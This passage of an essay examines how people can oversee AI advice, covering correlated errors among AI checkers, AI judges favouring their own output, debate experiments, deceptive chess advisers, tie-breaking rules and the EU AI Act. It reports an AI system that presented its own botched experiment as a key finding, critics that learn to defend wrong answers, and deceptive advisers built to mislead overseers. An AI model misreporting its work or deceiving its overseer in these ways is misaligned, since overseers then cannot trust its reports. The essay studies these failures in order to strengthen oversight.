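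For nine judges this gives about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise it above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. The models all agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. They were unanimous and wrong on the other 29, which would almost never happen with independent judges of the same ability.

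Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. The panel still had only 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes on other tasks, including some where it was much more accurate.

In mathematics, where answers are clearer, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would be wrong on only 2.3%. Because the count is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but the result suggests that testing checkers in pairs underestimates how often they are all wrong.

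Even when one model is right, people may not know which, and a commander whose systems disagree has this problem. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and perfectly choosing a model for each question would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing, and each either barely raised the score or lowered it. One of them, a small language model given a description of each model's strengths, picked the same model every time.

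Gorbett and colleagues found that using checkers from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. They read the internal activity of 15 models as the models judged true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example of two checkers that each miss 10% of errors, the same drop in correlation would cut shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, a smaller reduction than halving each checker's own miss rate would bring.

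### When only one system is right

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, which marked other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated less accurate models, because they shared some of those models' mistakes, and underrated more accurate ones. Such a judge cannot recognise a correct answer when its own answer is wrong. The result follows from the design, but any consensus gate that only compares outputs has the same design.

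If the systems discuss their answers, a single system with the correct answer could persuade the others. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using panels of seven AI judges, some instructed to start from a true belief about a scientific topic and others from a false one. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Using different models therefore seems to matter more when the systems exchange arguments than when someone only counts their votes, although the mixed panels were also more accurate to begin with.

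AI judges may also favour AI work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it. So if an overseer corrects a system's report and asks the same system which version is better, a verdict against her is weak evidence that she was wrong, because the system may have failed to recognise an improvement.

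### Critics that point out flaws

A critic is a system that looks for specific faults in a proposed answer to a question. The overseer then checks the faults it reports instead of the whole answer. This helps when a fault is easy to confirm but hard to find.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from an earlier round of Epoch's tests where a critic could have helped. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the report could have mistaken the error for a discovery. If a critic had pointed to the blank answers and the limit, that reader could have confirmed the mistake in minutes without knowing how to design such an experiment.

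A critic can also raise false or trivial objections, and a novel insight is easy to object to because it already looks wrong. The overseer needs critics whose objections she can test. If developers train a critic to convince people, it may learn to make persuasive objections instead of true ones, as Wen and colleagues' model learned to defend wrong answers.

Results with human judges are modest. In Palod and colleagues' small study of exam problems, arguments for and against the AI's answer seemed to help people judge it a little better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the output of an AI they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to help such judges meaningfully.

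### Debate in front of a human judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two equally capable systems defend different answers and reply to each other over several rounds, and then a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Training that rewards the winner also rewards exposing the other side's mistakes. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

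Debate between AI systems could get a novel insight accepted when a vote would reject it. Suppose one system defends Grant's plan and another attacks it. The attacker objects that the army will starve without its supply lines, and the defender answers with an estimate of the food on farms along the route. The commander can send scouts to check the farms, even if she could never have thought of the plan. But if the dispute depends on how the enemy's general will react, neither side can show her the answer, and she may choose whichever argument sounds more familiar.

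Carro and colleagues summarise the early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages. In 2023 and 2024, debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, because an honest debater could settle a point by quoting it. Without a hidden text, judges who saw debates did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. But an overseer often has the same facts as a more able system and needs help reasoning about them.

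More recent studies have tested people who start with strong or mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, while AI judges given human profiles and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues' human experiments had 507 participants in all and covered little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one statement, sometimes the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3%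 to 48.8%.

The improvement after debate is probably real, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages work out to 53 of 92 people choosing correctly, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The difference between the final scores with debate and with a single adviser could also be due to chance. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs without making people reliable judges.

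More confident judgements were more often right. People who had read a debate, including those who would later discuss it in groups, were right 61.3% of the time. When they were at least 85% confident, they were right 75.0% of the time, but only about a quarter of their judgements were that confident. The accuracy of several people's combined votes, weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

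Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave inconsistent results. When the AI judges were not told to hold any particular beliefs, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debates, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. An organisation therefore cannot assume that debate will help an AI judge just because it helped people.

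*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises work by Engels and colleagues, who compared ways of overseeing AI in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength between the overseer and the system being overseen, but every method did worse as that system became stronger.

### Honest and deceptive chess advisers

In the debates above, similar systems argue both sides, but an overseer may have to compare an honest adviser with one that is trying to mislead her. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, propose studying this in chess. A player would receive advice from a program far stronger than she is, built either to help her win or to make her lose. She would know only the probability of each.

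The player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to a suggested one. Because chess programs can evaluate both moves, researchers could measure how often she accepts good and bad advice. They could also find the lowest chance of honesty at which an adviser is worth listening to. Miller and colleagues say it would be worse news if players had to ignore advisers with a 40% chance of being honest than if they had to ignore only those below 20%.

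A player who cannot judge advice at all may still be right to follow a probably dishonest adviser. If a prize is behind one of ten doors, guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so she should follow an adviser that knows the right door if it is more than 10% likely to be honest. In chess, however, she usually has a decent move of her own, so she has more to lose from bad advice.

In another version, the player hears from honest and deceptive advisers at the same time, with the deceptive ones in the majority, or watches them debate. If two deceptive advisers recommend the same losing move and one honest adviser recommends a winning one, a player who follows the majority will choose the losing move. She has to judge the moves or the arguments instead, but a deceptive adviser can make any argument an honest one can. It would recommend moves that look good and fail only several turns later.

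Miller and colleagues point out that the best moves can look strange to people, so the honest adviser may have to recommend moves that look strong as well as being strong. A player who also has deceptive advisers might then never hear the most original ideas, because the honest one would expect her to reject them. Their paper proposes the experiment but reports no games, so the size of this loss is unknown.

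### Deciding whether to trust the checkers

An overseer who accepts advice because AI checkers approved it is deferring to the checkers. The conditions for justified deference therefore apply to them as much as to the original system. She needs to know how they have performed on similar questions and whether they make the same mistakes as the system they check.

She can test for shared mistakes by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many get past every checker. She should plant correct but surprising answers too, since a panel that rejects everything unusual would score very well on a test containing only errors. The hospital's doctor could use old cases in which an unlikely diagnosis proved right, provided the checkers had not seen them in training.

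Some mistakes can be detected even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models separately about opposite claims, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The test exposes six shared errors and misses the other four, where the models were consistently wrong. Checkers trained to be consistent will almost never fail this test, however often they are wrong together, so the test can show that checkers are unreliable but not that they are reliable.

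The overseer also has to decide what to do when the checkers disagree. If two systems disagree about whether the patient has a blood clot, the doctor can order a scan. A general considering a march like Grant's has no such test, and if he asks another AI system to settle the dispute, he has to decide whether to trust that system too.

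## Designing decisions around limited scrutiny

Besides adding checkers, an organisation can change the procedure around the overseer, such as what she sees first, which cases reach her, and how much can go wrong before somebody notices. Most of these changes don't make her better at judging advice, but some make the result depend less on how well she judges it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

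Usually, the overseer sees the system's recommendation and accepts or rejects it. Berger and colleagues compare this arrangement with a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system each decide the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

Suppose there are two options, everybody's errors are independent, and both people are equally accurate. The rule's accuracy is then

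accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1−pAI)pH + (1−pH)pAI·pH

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two, the second person has to choose correctly. With pH = 0.7 and pAI = 0.9, the total is 0.63 + 0.049 + 0.189 = 0.868. The doctor who received the same system's advice scored 0.834, and a doctor who accepted every recommendation would score 0.90. A second doctor has to look at 34% of the cases.

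The second doctor is right 70% of the time, so she sides with the system in 70% of the disputes where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. For the advised doctor, the figures were 60% and 40%.

The rule beats the AI alone only if

[pH/(1−pH)]² > pAI/(1−pAI)

If the system is right 90% of the time, the doctors have to be right more than 75% of the time, and if it is right 99% of the time, they need about 91%. The rule therefore helps most when people are nearly as accurate as the system. If a senior doctor settles the disputed cases and gets 85% of them right, accuracy rises to 91.9%. Berger and colleagues likewise suggest saving the most experienced people for the disputes.

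The researchers tested the rule on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Nobody worked under the rule itself. Instead, the researchers took answers that people had given without AI and paired them in every possible way. The rule was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and it needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases. Compared with 16 versions of advice that came with explanations or other aids, it was more accurate in 11 cases, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results involved fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

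The pooled results for disputes show where the advantage came from:

| How the dispute was settled | AI's answer won when it was right | AI's answer won when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first person saw the advice | 34% | 20% |
| A second person broke the tie | 71% | 53% |

These figures give a d′ of about 0.43 for the advised people and 0.48 for the tie-breakers, so the tie-breakers were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rule did better mainly because it settled more disputes in the AI's favour, and the AI was right in about 21 of every 34. Accepting the AI's answer in every dispute would have worked about as well.

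The rule also lets more errors through. Out of 100 cases, it accepted about seven wrong AI answers in disputes and missed six right ones. Ordinary advice accepted fewer than three wrong answers but missed 14 right ones. Ordinary advice is therefore the better choice if accepting an error is more than about 1.8 times as bad as missing a correct answer.

The rule may also lead doctors to reject novel insights more often than correct answers in general. If the system correctly diagnoses a clot but two doctors with the same training both diagnose a strained muscle, they outvote it without looking at its reasons. A hospital could show the tie-breaker both answers and the arguments for them, without revealing which came from the machine. The tie-breaker could then consider the reasons for an unfamiliar diagnosis, but a persuasive argument could also lead them to accept a wrong one.

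### Naming the move or flagging the position

A system can also draw attention to a decision without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two kinds of help in full games of chess, with about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it only told the player that the moment was critical (an "attention signal"). The players also played some games without help.

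Both signals led to better results than no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Attention signals made players slow down, and they played better both at that moment and afterwards. Attention signals alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players benefited less.

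Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after an action signal the "uncharted waters" effect. They think being told the move interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. The "divine move" paradox suggests another possible cause, which is that the best move led to positions the players did not understand. Players should think before they see the move if reduced effort is the problem. If they don't understand the resulting positions, the system should instead recommend moves they can follow up.

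An attention signal doesn't give the overseer an answer that she could wrongly accept, and a needless signal only wastes her time. If the system flags a patient's chest pain for a second look, the doctor may order a scan and find the clot herself. But the signal can only help her find answers that she could work out herself. A Go professional who knew that move 37 was critical would have thought longer, but would probably still have followed convention and played a different move.

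The chess program's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show which signal works better when the system is sometimes wrong. People also need time to work out what to do after an attention signal, so a pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs to be told which way to turn.

### Choosing when to give advice

A system can also withhold advice that is not worth the interruption. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang argue in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) that designers overlook the time an expert needs to reconcile every piece of contradictory advice.

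A simplified version of their reasoning applies to a choice between two options. Let q be the chance that the system is right in a particular dispute, a the chance that the expert accepts its advice, and c the cost of her time, measured in correct decisions. The system should speak only if

a(2q − 1) > c

because an accepted recommendation gains a correct decision with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q. Suppose q = 0.95 and c = 0.05. If the doctor has an even chance of accepting the advice, its expected value is 0.45, and the system should give it. If the diagnosis looks so absurd that she has only a 4% chance of accepting it, the value falls to 0.036, and the system should say nothing.

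A system built this way may withhold a novel insight because the expert would probably reject it. Wolczynski and colleagues want advisers to learn recommendations that are convincing as well as accurate. In their simulations, such advisers added more value than conventional ones, but an average gain can hide the loss of rare, unconvincing insights. An organisation could record what the system withheld and have someone with more time review the cases where the system was most confident.

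Silence also changes how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. Everybody chose first and could then change their answer. For one group, the AI always gave advice. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers compared how often people followed contradicting advice on the last two decisions, where both groups received it:

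| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups clearly responded differently, though the small fall among the others could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI was sometimes silent, which may be why they were more willing to listen.

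It is less clear that they became better judges. The AI's advice was always sound, so following it more could not hurt them. Each question also had two good answers, and the AI sometimes recommended switching from one to the other. The group that always received advice got two such suggestions on questions where the AI was silent for others, which may have made it seem less useful to people who had already chosen well. The participants had been told that the AI would speak when its advice would help, but the researchers chose the silent questions at random. A real system that is silent at the right times might earn more trust, but an overseer should want evidence that its silences are well timed.

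### Warnings and other friction

Designers often try to reduce overreliance with friction, meaning anything that makes advice slower or harder to accept. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a randomised trial of three kinds of friction with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. The LSAT advice was deliberately wrong about half of the time.

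One group saw the advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify it. Another saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third got the reasoning without the answer and had to work out what the model was recommending. A control group saw ordinary advice. The table shows the LSAT results, with a last column giving the accuracy that the same rates would produce for the doctor and her 90% system:

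| Form of advice | Correct contradicting advice followed | Incorrect contradicting advice followed | Doctor's accuracy at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.839 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.861 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.814 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.831 |

All three measures reduced overreliance. Highlighting and leaving out the answer also seemed to make people follow less of the correct advice, though this could be due to chance. That trade-off can be worthwhile when half of the advice is wrong, as it was here. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same changes would make the doctor slightly less accurate, because she would reject far more correct advice than wrong advice.

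Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following correct and incorrect advice, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be luck. On the jars, none of the measures clearly helped. Leaving out the answer cut the share of people who moved at all towards good advice from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. It also made people take much longer.

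The participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. Overseers who escalate only the cases they feel unsure about may therefore miss many mistakes.

Requiring people to answer before they see the advice is itself a form of friction, and every group in the trial had to do this. Green and others have found that answering first can help, but in a trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors benefited from AI whether they answered before or after seeing its advice.

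More specific information may work better than a general warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people notice false output from AI. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Cited sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task, though few studies have tested this.

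That result fits the earlier calculation, in which the doctor gained most by recognising the kinds of patient on whom the system was weak. A warning that the system often misses clots in pregnant patients helps her decide when to look harder, while a general warning that it can make mistakes only gives her reason to be more suspicious of all its advice, including its insights.

### Spending scrutiny where mistakes are hard to undo

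An overseer with limited time can check recommendations most carefully where a mistake would be serious and permanent, and let the organisation try other ideas on a small scale. For those ideas, the overseer only has to judge whether a surprising recommendation is worth testing, which is easier than judging whether it is right.

Suppose a supermarket chain has 200 shops, and its AI system recommends halving the number of products on sale. The managers expect customers to go elsewhere and give the idea a 30% chance of working. If it works, each shop will earn €50,000 more a year, mainly from less waste. If it fails, each will lose €150,000 a year.

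Changing every shop at once would produce an expected loss of €18 million over the year (0.3 × €10 million − 0.7 × €30 million = −€18 million). On that figure alone, the managers should reject the idea. But they could first halve the range in ten randomly chosen shops for three months and compare their profits with those of the other shops. A failure would then cost €375,000.

Suppose a trial like this gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The idea would both work and pass with a probability of 27%, and fail in reality but still pass with a probability of 7%. After a pass, the managers should therefore raise their belief from 30% to 79%. They could then run a second trial in 50 shops, and a second pass would raise it to 97%. The expected results, counting one year with the new range in all the shops plus the gains and losses during the trials, are:

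| Policy | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reject the idea | €0 |
| Change every shop at once | −€18 million |
| Change every shop after one successful trial | +€0.4 million |
| Change every shop after two successful trials | +€2.0 million |

The managers would have to believe the idea was more than 75% likely to work to justify changing every shop at once, but a chance of about 9% is enough to justify starting the two trials. They can therefore start the trials without settling whether such a strange idea has a 15% or a 40% chance of working.

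The plan should also limit what anyone can do before the second trial ends. If the chain cancels its supplier contracts or gives up warehouse space during the first trial, it can no longer return cheaply to the old range. The managers should focus their own scrutiny on those steps and on whether profit over three months is a good measure of success. They don't need to approve each product the system removes from ten shops.

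The calculation assumes that the two trials' errors are independent. If customers put up with the smaller range for six months and then drift away, neither trial will show the loss. The chain should keep the old range in a few shops for another year or two and have somebody who did not run the trials compare the results. This can catch slow harm while most of it is still reversible.

If managers also run small trials of a random tenth of the recommendations they reject, wherever that is safe, they will gradually learn how often advice that looks wrong to them is right.

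The doctor follows the same principle when she orders a scan before giving a blood thinner. Acting in stages helps less with the cancer screening decision, where even a small trial takes a decade, and not at all when a decision is urgent and permanent.

### Paying for vigilance

Even a good procedure fails if the people following it stop paying attention. A calculation with invented figures shows why keeping people vigilant costs more as errors become rarer, which is known as the human-AI contracting paradox.

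Suppose careful checking costs an overseer €2 of effort per case and always catches an error if there is one. Her employer cannot see how carefully she checks, only whether an error later causes harm. It therefore promises her a bonus for each case, which she loses if an error gets through. If she doesn't check, she loses the bonus only when the system happens to be wrong, which has probability e. Checking is worth her while only if the bonus is at least €2/e:

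| System's error rate | Bonus needed per case | Harm prevented per case, if an error costs €50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €5,000 |
| 1% | €200 | €500 |
| 0.1% | €2,000 | €50 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer would have to pay €2,000 to prevent an average of €50 in harm, so it gives up on checking. But checking takes only €2 of effort, so both sides would be better off if the employer could see that effort and pay for it directly.

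Paying the reviewer for each error she reports would be cheaper, but it would reward her for calling correct advice wrong, and novel insights would be the easiest to call wrong. An employer could instead hide known errors in 5% of the cases and pay €40 for each one she catches, which averages €2 a case if she catches them all. It would also have to include surprising recommendations that are known to be correct and deduct pay when she rejects them. Otherwise she could earn the most by rejecting everything.

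The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends that people decide when to trust an AI system instead of checking everything it produces. This approach saves effort, but it requires people who still know the work well enough to decide.

### Losing the skill to check

Overseers get less practice at finding errors as systems improve. Someone who reviews 50 cases a day will see about five errors a day if the system is wrong 10% of the time, but only about one every 20 working days if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. She also gets less practice at the underlying task, which Bainbridge worried about in automated plants.

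Most of the evidence Berger and colleagues cite on loss of skill comes from settings other than professional oversight. People who rely on satellite navigation learn their surroundings more slowly and less accurately, and some early studies in education found that students learned less when they relied heavily on AI. Other studies found benefits when people used AI only some of the time, or tried to solve the problem themselves first. The effect therefore seems to depend on how people use AI, and those who keep making their own decisions may keep more of their skill.

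The tie-breaking rule has an advantage here because the first person decides every case unaided, but its accuracy also suffers more if skill fades anyway. If both doctors' accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the rule's accuracy falls from 0.868 to 0.792, while the system alone still scores 0.90. The hospital would then have a stronger reason to stop consulting the doctors, which would leave them with even less practice.

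### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it, which allows for a staged scheme like the one described above.

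Overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and to stop it safely, for example with a stop button. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This guards against false matches, but one person's doubt is enough to block a correct match, so the requirement is stricter than the tie-breaking rule.

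As of 5 December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Lawmakers delayed the start partly because technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

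Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of this. Article 14 has no matching warning about rejecting correct advice. That is understandable in a safety law, but a company could satisfy the provision on automation bias with overseers who reject most of the system's insights.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

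Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that mandates for human oversight can do more harm than good. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies therefore give false reassurance, which lets governments adopt poor algorithms and blame the staff who operate them when something goes wrong.

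One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin court case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider its scores as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the first premise of the dilemma. The court tried to let judges benefit from the scores without being influenced by them.

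Another example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched the wrong man. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use the system were more responsible than those who had to work with it.

He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and approved it through a democratic process.

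Green accepts that better design could improve human oversight but treats how much as an open empirical question. The tie-breaking results are partly encouraging because a change of procedure raised accuracy without training. But the tie-breakers still let through more than half of the AI's errors in disputes, so the results do not justify a policy whose purpose is to stop errors.

A defender of mandates can also reply that oversight need not be reliable to be useful. In the earlier calculation, even the mediocre doctor reduced total harm when errors were serious enough, but only for a narrow range of system accuracies. We have to measure to know whether a real overseer is working within that range. This supports Green's demand for evidence more than it supports a general mandate.

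The stronger argument for human oversight is that approving a system before use cannot catch faults that appear later. If a sensor breaks or a hospital starts treating a different kind of patient, someone on the spot has to notice and be able to stop the system. Even an overseer who cannot judge a subtle diagnosis may notice when every patient starts receiving the same one. Green's proposal allows this kind of oversight where evidence shows that it works.

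An overseer does not have to take all the blame. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. A regulator could go further and ask an organisation to measure, before it uses a system, how many errors its overseers stop and how many correct but surprising recommendations they reject.
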